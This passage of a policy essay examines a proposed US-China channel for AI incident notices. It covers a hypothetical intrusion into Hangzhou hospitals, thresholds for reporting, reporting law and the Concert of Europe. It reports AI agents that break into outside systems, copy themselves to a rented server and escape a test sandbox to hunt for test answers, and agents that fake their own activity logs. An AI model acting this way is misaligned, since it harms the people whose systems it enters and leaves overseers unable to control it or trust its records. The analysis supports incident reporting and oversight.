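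Meanwhile, the software company in Hangzhou has seen strange logins and called China's national computer emergency team, which traces them to American addresses by mid-afternoon. Some hospitals have switched to paper records. The Ministry of State Security has also heard about the incident. Its officers are likely to suspect American intelligence first, and that suspicion will get harder to dispel with each hour.

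The notice leaves Washington at 4 a.m. on Saturday, 5 p.m. in Beijing. It states that an AI agent belonging to an American company entered the listed systems without authorisation, that the company halted its test at 10 a.m. Beijing time, and that copies may remain. It lists the passwords the agent stole and the traces defenders can use to recognise its files. It adds that the cause is under investigation and that another message will follow within three hours. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt ten minutes later.

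The lab took four hours after the discovery to call the government, and the government took another three to send the notice. Transmission took moments, so a faster line would have made almost no difference. If the lab had called after one hour, the notice would have gone out three hours sooner.

At 7 p.m., Beijing sends four questions. Has the agent stopped? Did it copy patients' records? Did the American government know about the test? Which model was it? The lab can help with the first two. The State Department can answer the third, though Beijing may not believe it. The lab may refuse to answer the fourth, because it has not announced the model.

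Beijing is just as likely to send no questions, because the leadership has not decided what to think. The notice would still have been worth sending, because engineers in Hangzhou can change the stolen passwords and delete the agent's files even if no one in Beijing replies to Washington, provided that the Cyberspace Administration passes the details on. The worst delay on the Chinese side would occur if the foreign ministry held the notice while officials discussed its political meaning.

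The promised update arrives at 8 p.m. The lab has found a copy of the agent running on a rented server in Singapore, so the intrusion is continuing even though the company has ended its test. Officials should send such a correction before they are sure of it, though they will be tempted to wait. Beijing will probably discover the server and, if it hadn't been told, would then doubt everything else in the notice.

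The two countries' defences might also interfere with each other at this stage. Jiang worries that in automated cyber exchanges, one side's defensive AI could react to suspicious activity and the other side could mistake the reaction for an attack. For example, Chinese software might try to disable the server in Singapore and damage the systems of American firms that rent space on the same machines. Washington can reduce this danger by sending Beijing an update that says who is shutting the server down and when, and by asking about any countermeasures already under way.

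By Sunday morning in Beijing, the server is off and the hospitals are restoring their systems. The urgent phase ends with a last message proposing a review. Six weeks later, specialists from both governments, the lab and the Hangzhou company go through the event together, comparing records to see how long each side took to tell the other what it knew. In Godek and Elmgren's proposed dialogue, a subgroup would conduct this review and the coordinating group would change the procedures.

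The review could also stall, because the lab's lawyers will worry about lawsuits and China may ask to examine the agent itself. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers think they need access to a system to judge its safety, while people in Washington easily take such arguments as pressure to hand over American technology. A sensible compromise would limit the review to the timeline, the traces on Chinese machines and the lab's account of what it has fixed.

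### Could a government use the channel to lie?

A government that had ordered the intrusion could also send a notice calling it an accident, and nothing in the agreement would prevent this. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel has no enforcement or verification, so she judges it as a confidence-building measure and not as arms control.

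How far Beijing should believe a notice depends on how often a guilty government would send one. Say that Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects Washington to send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one after 30 per cent of attacks. When a notice arrives, the probability of an accident is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

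The notice has moved Beijing from 50 to 73 per cent, which is not much to rely on with hospitals offline. Now make the sender include everything the receiver needs to throw the intruder out. An attacker who does that ruins its own operation, so false notices become rare, perhaps 5 per cent of attacks. The probability of an accident rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.94$$

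The figures are invented, but they show why stolen passwords and file traces belong in the notice. They help the defenders even if the sender is lying about its motives, and a lying sender has to give up access it could still use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. Including the passwords offers less protection when the damage is already done, because a spy who has finished copying the patients' records loses nothing by handing them over.

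With the same numbers, the probability that the incident was an accident falls to about 17 per cent if no notice arrives. Silence from Washington, which meant nothing in particular before the channel existed, now looks like guilt, even if a lab has just not yet told its government about an accident. A channel between governments could therefore make some accidents more dangerous unless companies report to their own governments quickly.

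### Would a notice give too much away?

A notice reveals that a lab's safeguards failed, and it may reveal how. If the agent entered through a software flaw that nobody else knew about, an American warning could give Chinese hackers a new way into every other computer that has it. If Washington instead tells Beijing that criminals have copied a model's weights, Chinese intelligence may go looking for the criminals to get the model.

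In a case like Hangzhou the loss is fairly small, because the agent is already on Chinese machines and Chinese analysts can study what it did there. The sender can also describe how to block an attack without explaining how to carry one out, and warn the software's maker at the same time so that a fix is on its way. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this kind that do not reveal sensitive details.

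The theft is the harder case. Washington would have to weigh the chance that China obtains the model against the chance that China mistakes the criminals' attacks for American ones, and sometimes it would reasonably decide to wait. Secrecy rules could also limit what it tells Beijing. Under an executive order of June 2026, the benchmark for judging a model's hacking abilities is classified, so an official might not be free to say how dangerous a stolen model is. The two sides can solve part of this beforehand by clearing a few plain descriptions for release, such as "able to break into most office networks without human help", because officials who first discuss the wording during an incident will probably choose to send nothing.

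### Would one side demand a price?

Americans wary of the channel expect China to ask for something in return for joining. Elmgren and Koh take the worry seriously, because China has done this with earlier mechanisms. They answer that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both fear the same accidents, and they find some evidence that both do. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in each capital, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who argued the American case in Shanghai and Beijing in spring 2026, maintain in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that cooperating on such risks is not a concession.

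So far the record is mildly encouraging. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington left chip export controls out of its proposal, and Beijing agreed to a channel within a week. Kimmel advises keeping disputes like export controls in the economic talks, though this is hard when the same officials lead both sets of talks.

Even if the two sides have similar fears, they may still bargain over the line later, because they might use it very differently. If American labs have the strongest agents, most of the notices may come from Washington. Beijing can hardly demand concessions for receiving a warning about its own hospitals, but it could demand them for a reply. Washington would want to know that Beijing has understood the event as an accident, and Beijing would lose little by withholding that reassurance. Washington can reduce this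 leverage by sending notices whether or not it gets answers, but it would have to defend the practice to members of Congress, who may ask why the United States keeps warning a rival that does not reply.

Kimmel also raises the possibility that both governments want to talk and then do nothing. A channel looks good on a list of summit results, and each government can present itself as responsible without staffing a desk. Setting a fixed date for the first test message would be an easy way to find out, because a government that only wanted the announcement would have to keep finding reasons to postpone the test.

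## What should count as an incident, and would a government know in time?

The September agreement between the United States and China does not define an "AI incident", so a duty officer in either capital would have to guess which events to report. Governments have already written rules for which nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks to report, but writing those rules has been easier than getting governments to apply them to their own incidents.

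### Rules for radiation and disease

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a state must notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency of some accidents, saying what happened, when and where. The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross into another country in amounts that could affect safety there. The convention does not require notice of an accident that stays inside the plant, even a severe one.

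Japan contacted the agency on the day the Fukushima accident began in 2011, but later conceded that it should have given its neighbours more warning before releasing contaminated water into the sea. Notification worked less well in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium and no government reported a release. French and German institutes traced the cloud towards the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify never applied.

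Even so, Europe knew within days that something had happened, because anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation. AI accidents leave no comparable trace, and the victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell whose AI agent was responsible.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 cover diseases that nobody has identified yet, so governments assess each event by answering four questions. Is its effect on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? A government has up to 48 hours to make this assessment after an urgent report reaches the national level. If it answers yes to any two questions, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notice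 whatever the answers.

China's first reports of COVID-19 show how much depends on that assessment. Doctors in Wuhan had told local health officials about unusual pneumonia cases by 27 December 2019. On 31 December the city's health commission posted a notice about 27 cases, and the WHO's office in Beijing found it on the commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day. The regulations required an initial reply within 24 hours, but Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, when they had counted 44 cases.

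A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause looks both serious and unusual, which is enough for a notice. Beijing maintains that it informed the WHO promptly, but this is hard to verify because nobody outside the government knows when it finished its assessment. Officials had even more discretion over the question about spread. Until mid-January they reported no clear evidence of transmission between people, and they confirmed it only on January 20.

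Governments also have a reason to be slow to report incidents. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus within days of noticing it. Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa almost at once, and South African officials complained that the world was punishing their country for good science.

The health rules have two features worth copying for AI. First, an official can answer the four questions quickly, without knowing what caused the event. Second, the WHO may act on a press report or a tip and ask a government to verify it, so a government can't prevent scrutiny of an event just by failing to report it.

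### What would existing definitions catch?

Governments and researchers have defined AI incidents for several purposes, and the definitions differ mainly in whether harm must already have occurred.

| Definition | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | An AI system's development, use or malfunction harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | None |
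| OECD, "AI hazard" | An event could plausibly lead to an incident | None |
| US federal guidance, "control incident" | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls | None; the guidance is voluntary |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, with most testing excluded | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
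| EU, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Elmgren and Koh, for a US-China channel | An event endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | None; notice is voluntary |

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also has separate terms for a serious incident and for a disaster, which exceeds a community's capacity to cope. Its common reporting framework lists 29 items to report about an event, including the kind of harm, how severe it was, who suffered it and what the system was doing. The framework is a sound basis for comparing a thousand past cases, but it is less suited to a crisis channel. It covers harms such as discrimination by hiring software, which the United States has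 no need to report to China, and severity is often the last thing anyone learns. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events and took a month to raise it to 7, so a notice that depended on the severity rating would have come far too late.

American agencies wrote their definition of an incident for developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the definition applies whether or not anybody outside the company is affected, and that near-misses have a separate term. It excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving. An NSA press release (2026) summarizes the definition more narrowly, referring to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent switched off its own monitoring inside a lab, that would count under the definition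 but perhaps not under the NSA's summary.

Neither wording would work unchanged between governments. The Chinese government does not need to hear about a monitoring failure contained within a San Francisco company, but it would very much want to know if criminals had stolen an American model or tricked one into attacking power stations. The federal definition addresses neither of those cases.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026) proposes communication mechanisms for major safety incidents, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure, software vulnerabilities and "unexpected frontier model behavior". The last item is too broad, because it would cover events that labs see every day. But Xiao identifies the events that matter most to a crisis channel, which are false warnings, misclassifications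 and unintended cyber actions that the other side could take for hostile acts.

At a meeting in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American experts worked on a framework for sorting events into tiers by seriousness, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They discussed how to manage risks in specific scenarios, compared what each side means by "loss of control", and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The CISS summary does not list the tiers, so it is hard to judge whether an official could use them. Working from cases still seems the right method, because two governments can agree that a particular scenario involving a runaway agent belongs in the top tier, even though they may never agree on a definition of loss of control.

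Tiers would also fit Chinese practice, which sorts most emergencies into four grades. For example, under rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, an event reaches the second-lowest grade, where the duty to report begins, if it leaks personal data about more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. Thresholds like these are easy to apply once somebody has counted the losses, but nobody will have done that in the first hours of an AI incident.

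### A four-question test

A test for the US-China channel could follow the health regulations and ask:

1. Has an AI system acted outside its operator's control, or has somebody stolen it?
2. Has it reached systems or people in the other country, or is it likely to?
3. Could it kill people or interrupt an essential service?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

Two yeses would call for a notice within 24 hours of the government first hearing of the event, even if it has not finished assessing it. The one exception would be a yes to only the second and fourth questions, which should not be enough. A gang that uses AI agents on American servers to defraud customers of a Chinese bank would produce a yes to the second question and perhaps to the fourth, and such fraud is common.

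The answer to at least three of the questions is yes for a naval drone that loses contact and heads for a Chinese destroyer, and for a stolen frontier model on sale to criminals. If faulty diagnostic software harms patients in Ohio, the answer is yes only to the third question, and the matter stays domestic.

### What happened in 2026?

The escapes of AI agents in 2026 are better test cases than invented ones, because the answers to these questions were unclear at the time. In early summer OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

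Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 16 July it disclosed the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible and that its security team had also noticed the unusual activity. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the case (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but the date of the first contact is not public.

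Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes a technical report in which the company conceded, with hindsight, that early signals could have prompted a faster response. A government relying on public announcements would have learned on 16 July that an unknown party had carried out an attack, and only five days later that it was an accident. If the victim had been a platform in Shanghai, Chinese officials could have concluded during those five days that American intelligence was behind it.

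The Australian case was smaller and far slower. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

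The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, until staff did their daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. They began to verify it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the case public, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports him saying that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information.

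News of the intrusion took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the event in its records and 29 more to send an email, and the Australian government took the last nine. By the end nobody was hiding much, and Australia is a close ally of the United States. The same delay in telling China could have gone badly if Chinese analysts had meanwhile discovered for themselves that the portal was compromised.

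Hoefer describes two useful comparisons from Anthropic. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete American visa applications in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

The table applies the four questions to these cases, taking "the other country" to be whichever foreign country the agent might affect.

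| Case | Out of control or stolen? | Reached another country? | Grave harm possible? | Could look like an attack? | Notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Possibly | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely, from an ally | Yes |
| The same portal, if Chinese | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Police tip | Yes | No | No | No | No |

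The test sorts these cases roughly as it should, but the Hugging Face result is shaky. Hugging Face is an American company, and the argument for notifying Beijing is that the agents could move freely on the internet and that Chinese developers publish their models on the platform. An official who wanted to spare an American company embarrassment could have answered no to the second question and called the matter domestic. Officials in Wuhan had similar discretion when they judged whether the virus was spreading. A test can narrow that discretion, and listing some events that always require notice, as the health regulations do for smallpox, would narrow it further. An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems and is still running would be a good first entry on the list.

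The existing definitions work less well. California's law requires no report about the Hugging Face case, as a state official said at a hearing in August. The definition that Elmgren and Koh propose would probably exclude both that case and the Medicare portal case, since neither needed an urgent, large-scale response. They reasonably want to keep the line free for emergencies, but a minor intrusion into a Chinese ministry could need explaining even if it did no damage.

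### The price of false alarms

A lower threshold brings in more events that turn out to be nothing. Suppose that labs in one country raise 100 alarms in a year about agents that may have escaped, and that 5 of the escapes are real. Officials screen the alarms before sending notices abroad. Their screening catches 80 per cent of the real escapes and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the other 95. The share of notices that concern a real escape is then

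$$\frac{5 \times 0.80}{5 \times 0.80 + 95 \times 0.10} = \frac{4}{4 + 9.5} \approx 0.30$$

The other government would receive 13 or 14 notices a year, about 70 per cent of them false, and would not be told about one of the five real escapes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real events are rare, as they are likely to be here. OpenAI went through billions of runs to find a handful of them.

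Stricter screening would help only modestly, because it would also miss more real escapes. If officials wrongly reported only 5 per cent of the false alarms but, because of their caution, caught only 60 per cent of the real escapes, they would send 3 true notices and 4.75 false ones. About 39 per cent of notices would then be real, up nine percentage points, but the number of unreported real escapes would double from one to two.

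The looser screening seems right, as long as the sender marks a notice as unconfirmed and withdraws it promptly if it proves wrong. After a needless notice, the receiving side spends a few hours checking logs and the sender suffers some embarrassment. Without a notice, Chinese investigators might conclude that an American AI agent in a hospital network was a weapon.

A duty officer who has read nine false notices in a row will be slower to wake anyone about the tenth. Small clerical errors can also do harm. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted the rest of the European Union to a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant. The leak released nothing into the environment, but Slovenia sent its first messages to neighbouring countries on a form meant for exercises, and Austrian officials complained about the mix-up.

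The most effective remedy is for labs to keep better records of what each agent did, which would let engineers dismiss many alarms before any official saw them. If 20 of every 100 alarms that reached the government were real, the original screening would produce 16 true notices and 8 false ones, so two in three notices would be worth the other side's attention.

### How would Washington find out?

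In the cases above, no government is known to have noticed the event first. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in old records. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, which became public through Reuters' reporting. A channel between governments can carry only what at least one of them knows, so its usefulness depends heavily on domestic reporting rules.

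The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. An executive order in June 2026 imposed no formal obligations on developers and did not address a national reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A House bill introduced that month would require reports, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most dangerous cases, and fines could reach $2 million, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. The bill covers attempts by an AI system to evade control or resist a shutdown, as well as actual damage.

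Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. At a hearing on 2 December about the agents' hacks, Democrats promised new reporting requirements, and Republicans answered that agencies should first use the laws they have. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) quotes one Republican, Eric Burlison, who worried that a rule taking two or three years to write would be out of date when it took effect. That is a fair objection to detailed technical standards, but it has less force against a duty to make a phone call, which would not need to change much between generations of models.

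Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House will probably report a great deal anyway. But if the Pentagon receives the first reports, someone will have to pass them on to whichever civilian office talks to Beijing, and Chinese officials may wonder what the Pentagon did with a report before they heard about it.

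The binding duties to report incidents are in state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted frontier AI laws with incident-reporting rules. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

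Three features of the Californian law limit its use in a crisis. First, its definition of an incident leaves out most of what happened in 2026. It covers loss of control only where this causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running (KQED). Second, California's officials may pass a report to the federal government but do not have to. Third, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. Had the law applied to the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Canberra. The seven-day limit in the House bill would have expired on 19 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the intrusion.

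### Would Brussels or Beijing know sooner?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to its AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for infrastructure incidents, five for cybersecurity incidents, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. An American lab that has signed the code may therefore have to report an accident to the AI Office that no federal law requires it to report to the US government. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it is uncertain how far that exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test and does damage outside.

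Chinese deadlines are much shorter. Under the cybersecurity rules of November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident of the second-lowest grade or above within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. They can send the basic facts first and the cause later. If an American AI agent broke into a large hospital group in Hangzhou and caused enough disruption to reach that grade, the Chinese government could hear of it within hours, possibly days before Washington did. But the rules mainly cover incidents on an operator's own network, so it is unclear whether a Chinese lab would have to report that its agent had broken into a system in California.

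China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, so the leadership is more likely to treat such an event as its responsibility. But it is a general plan that divides emergencies into types, assigns responsibility to different levels of government, and leaves the procedures to more specific plans. No AI incident plan with its own thresholds and reporting deadlines is publicly known. A company or local office that fears blame also has a reason to delay reporting, as officials in Wuhan did, and an hourly deadline may not change that. Chinese developers had disclosed no escapes when KQED looked into the question in July. They may have had none, not found them, or kept them quiet.

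### Getting companies to report early

A company that reports an escape early takes a legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed and when the company found out, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. Johnson explains that American computer crime law requires an intention to break in, and in many of these cases no person had asked the agent to do so. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do. That might make labs test more carefully, but it would also mean that an engineer who called the government to report an escape would be close to confessing to a crime.

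One way round this is to protect the early report but not the conduct it describes. If a company told the government within a day, nobody could use the report against it in court, but investigators could still prove the same facts from other evidence. Victims would lose little, because many of these reports would never be written without that protection. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance think tank, have similarly recommended that reporting systems cover near-misses and encourage candour.

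Detection is harder to fix by law. The federal guidance calls for labs to keep tamper-proof logs, and the Hugging Face case shows why. The agents faked parts of their own activity records, according to the evaluator METR, whose findings Mission Local summarises. A government that relies on such records could, in good faith, send Beijing a notice that misstates where the agent had been.

Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but would start on the channel now because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop. That seems right, because a working channel would also show each government what it was failing to learn from its own companies. The two sides still need to agree on what to report. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warned in November that they had no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. Officials on each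 side could start by separately deciding which of the 2026 cases they would have reported and then comparing their answers, without sharing any secrets.

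## Could a standing council of powers, like the Concert of Europe, manage AI crises?

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out every other government, even one with a runaway AI agent operating on its territory. A standing council of several powers would meet regularly, even when there was no crisis, so that its members could agree on a joint response when something went wrong. The usual precedent is the Concert of Europe, through which Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia handled many of their disputes after the Napoleonic Wars. None of the five fought another between 1815 and 1854, though scholars still disagree about how much the Concert contributed to that peace.

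### Congresses, then conferences

In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance against France, which they had just defeated for the second time. The treaty committed them "to renew their Meetings at fixed periods" to discuss common interests and ways of keeping the peace. European governments had often held congresses to end wars, but promising to keep meeting afterwards was new.

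The first of these congresses, at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, went well. The four allies agreed to withdraw their occupation troops from France and admitted it to their meetings, although they secretly renewed the alliance against it. The next congresses, at Troppau in 1820, Laibach in 1821 and Verona in 1822, dealt largely with revolutions in Italy and Spain and divided the members. Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to suppress revolutions abroad. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, had already objected that nobody had intended the alliance as "an Union for the Government of the World". In 1823 France invaded Spain, against British wishes, to restore the Spanish king's powers, and the regular congresses ended.

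Conferences of ambassadors took their place. When a crisis arose, the powers' ambassadors in one capital, often London, met under the host's foreign minister until they had settled the matter or given up. They could start quickly because they already lived there. Each conference had a single subject, so Britain could work with Russia on Greece without endorsing Russian views about Naples. The conferences had no secretariat or voting procedure, and any power could stay away.

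The main rule was that no power should change the settlement alone. In practice, this rule governed procedure more than outcomes. In 1870, Russia announced that it would no longer obey a treaty that barred its warships from the Black Sea. The powers met in London the following January and declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the other signatories' consent. They then agreed to lift the ban.

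### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The settlement of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. In August 1830, Brussels rebelled against the Dutch king, William I, who asked the other powers for troops. Prussia had an army nearby on the Rhine. France warned that if Prussian soldiers entered Belgium, French soldiers would too.

The five powers' representatives met in London on 4 November, ten weeks after the rising. On the first day they called for a ceasefire, and most of the fighting stopped. In December they accepted that the union was finished. In January they drew up terms of separation, declared that Belgium would be permanently neutral, and promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any separate advantage there.

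Two weeks later the Belgian congress offered the crown to a son of King Louis-Philippe of France. The conference had decided to exclude members of the five powers' ruling families, and Lord Palmerston, the new British foreign secretary, let Paris know that Britain would fight to keep a French prince off the throne. Louis-Philippe refused the crown on his son's behalf. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to Britain.

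In August 1831 William invaded Belgium, and a French army marched in and made him withdraw. Palmerston now wanted the French out as well. He wrote privately that if they stayed, there would be a general war within days, and by the end of September they had gone. William refused to sign the settlement until 1839, even after a French siege drove his garrison from Antwerp. By then the powers had recorded about seventy protocols, which was their name for the minutes of their decisions.

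The conference gave each power a place to say how far it would go. It also made concessions easier, because Louis-Philippe could present his refusal of the crown as loyalty to a joint decision rather than as a retreat before Palmerston. But the powers were also lucky. The tsar had been ready to send troops to William until Poland revolted against Russia in late November 1830 and he needed them at home.

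### The Crimea and July 1914

In 1853 Russia demanded a formal right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire, and that July it occupied two Ottoman provinces to make the sultan agree. In Vienna, the British, French and Prussian ambassadors met the Austrian foreign minister and wrote a compromise note for the sultan to send to the tsar. Russia accepted it within days. The Ottoman government, which had no part in the drafting, asked for changes, and Russia refused them.

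In September, a Berlin newspaper printed a Russian analysis according to which the note granted much of what Russia had originally demanded. Britain and France dropped the note. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them in March 1854.

The mediators in Vienna made two mistakes that a council on AI could easily repeat. They agreed on wording that each side understood differently, and they wrote terms for a government that was absent from the talks and could reject them. Better drafting might not have been enough. Tsar Nicholas I had already sent in his army and would have had to withdraw it with little gained. Napoleon III of France stood to gain from splitting the coalition that had defeated his uncle.

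Sixty years later the method still sometimes worked. In 1912 and 1913 the ambassadors in London, under the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey, helped keep two Balkan wars from spreading. Grey tried again after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, with 48 hours to reply. On 26 July Grey invited Germany, France and Italy to a conference of ambassadors, and asked Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia to hold off on military operations while it met.

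France and Italy accepted. Russia wanted to try direct talks with Vienna first, but was willing to attend if they failed. Germany refused on 27 July, saying it could not bring its ally before what would amount to a court of arbitration. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the next day, and a week later most of the great powers were fighting.

Germany did not want a mediator, because it had been urging Austria-Hungary to act before anyone could mediate. It also expected to be outvoted, since only Austria-Hungary had firmly supported it at a conference on Morocco in 1906, and it could not count on Italy. Austria-Hungary had its own grievance, because in the autumn of 1913 Serbia had respected the London ambassadors' decision about Albania only after Austria-Hungary threatened war. A duty to attend would have made Germany's refusal more embarrassing, but a government willing to risk a European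 war would probably have accepted the embarrassment.

The pace of events also mattered. The declaration of war came five days after the ultimatum, whereas the Belgian conference had taken ten weeks just to convene.

### Why did the powers hold back?

Paul Schroeder argues in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) that a generation of war had taught statesmen that taking whatever they could made everyone less safe. They came to agree on what a power could decently do, and even the two strongest, Britain and Russia, accepted limits. Robert Jervis also thinks the restraint was real, but in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) he explains it through incentives. A long war against a would-be conqueror leaves the winners exhausted, afraid of another war and used to working together. Regular contact then makes restraint safer, because a power that holds back is less likely to be taken by surprise.

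A simple game shows how these incentives work. In a dispute between two powers, each can hold back or grab an advantage. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both grab, each gets P. A power that grabs alone gets T, while the one that held back gets S. As long as R is greater than T and P is greater than S, a power does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above

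$$p^* = \frac{P - S}{(P - S) + (R - T)}$$

If mutual restraint is worth 4 to each power (R), grabbing an advantage while the other holds back 3 (T), both grabbing 0 (P), and being caught out −2 (S), a power needs to be at least 67 per cent confident that the other will hold back before it does the same. If meetings give enough warning to halve the loss from being caught out, S rises to −1 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. As memories of the last war fade, a quick grab looks more tempting. If T rises to 3.8 while S stays at −1, the threshold climbs to 83 per cent, which fits Jervis's view that concerts do not last. Once T is greater than R, grabbing is the better choice however trustworthy the other side is, and a decisive lead in AI might be valuable enough to have that effect.

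Jennifer Mitzen gives more weight to talking, arguing in *Power in Concert* (2013) that governments which had publicly committed to keeping the peace together had to justify their conduct to each other in those terms, and that this changed what they did. Branislav Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005) explains the peace by how the settlement distributed land, without relying on norms or talk. The powers able to defend the new borders also had an interest in defending them, so the settlement enforced itself.

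Korina Kagan doubts that the Concert had much effect. *The Myth of the European Concert* (1997) examines the powers' rivalry over the declining Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841, when the stakes were high, and finds that they pursued their own interests much as they would have without the Concert.

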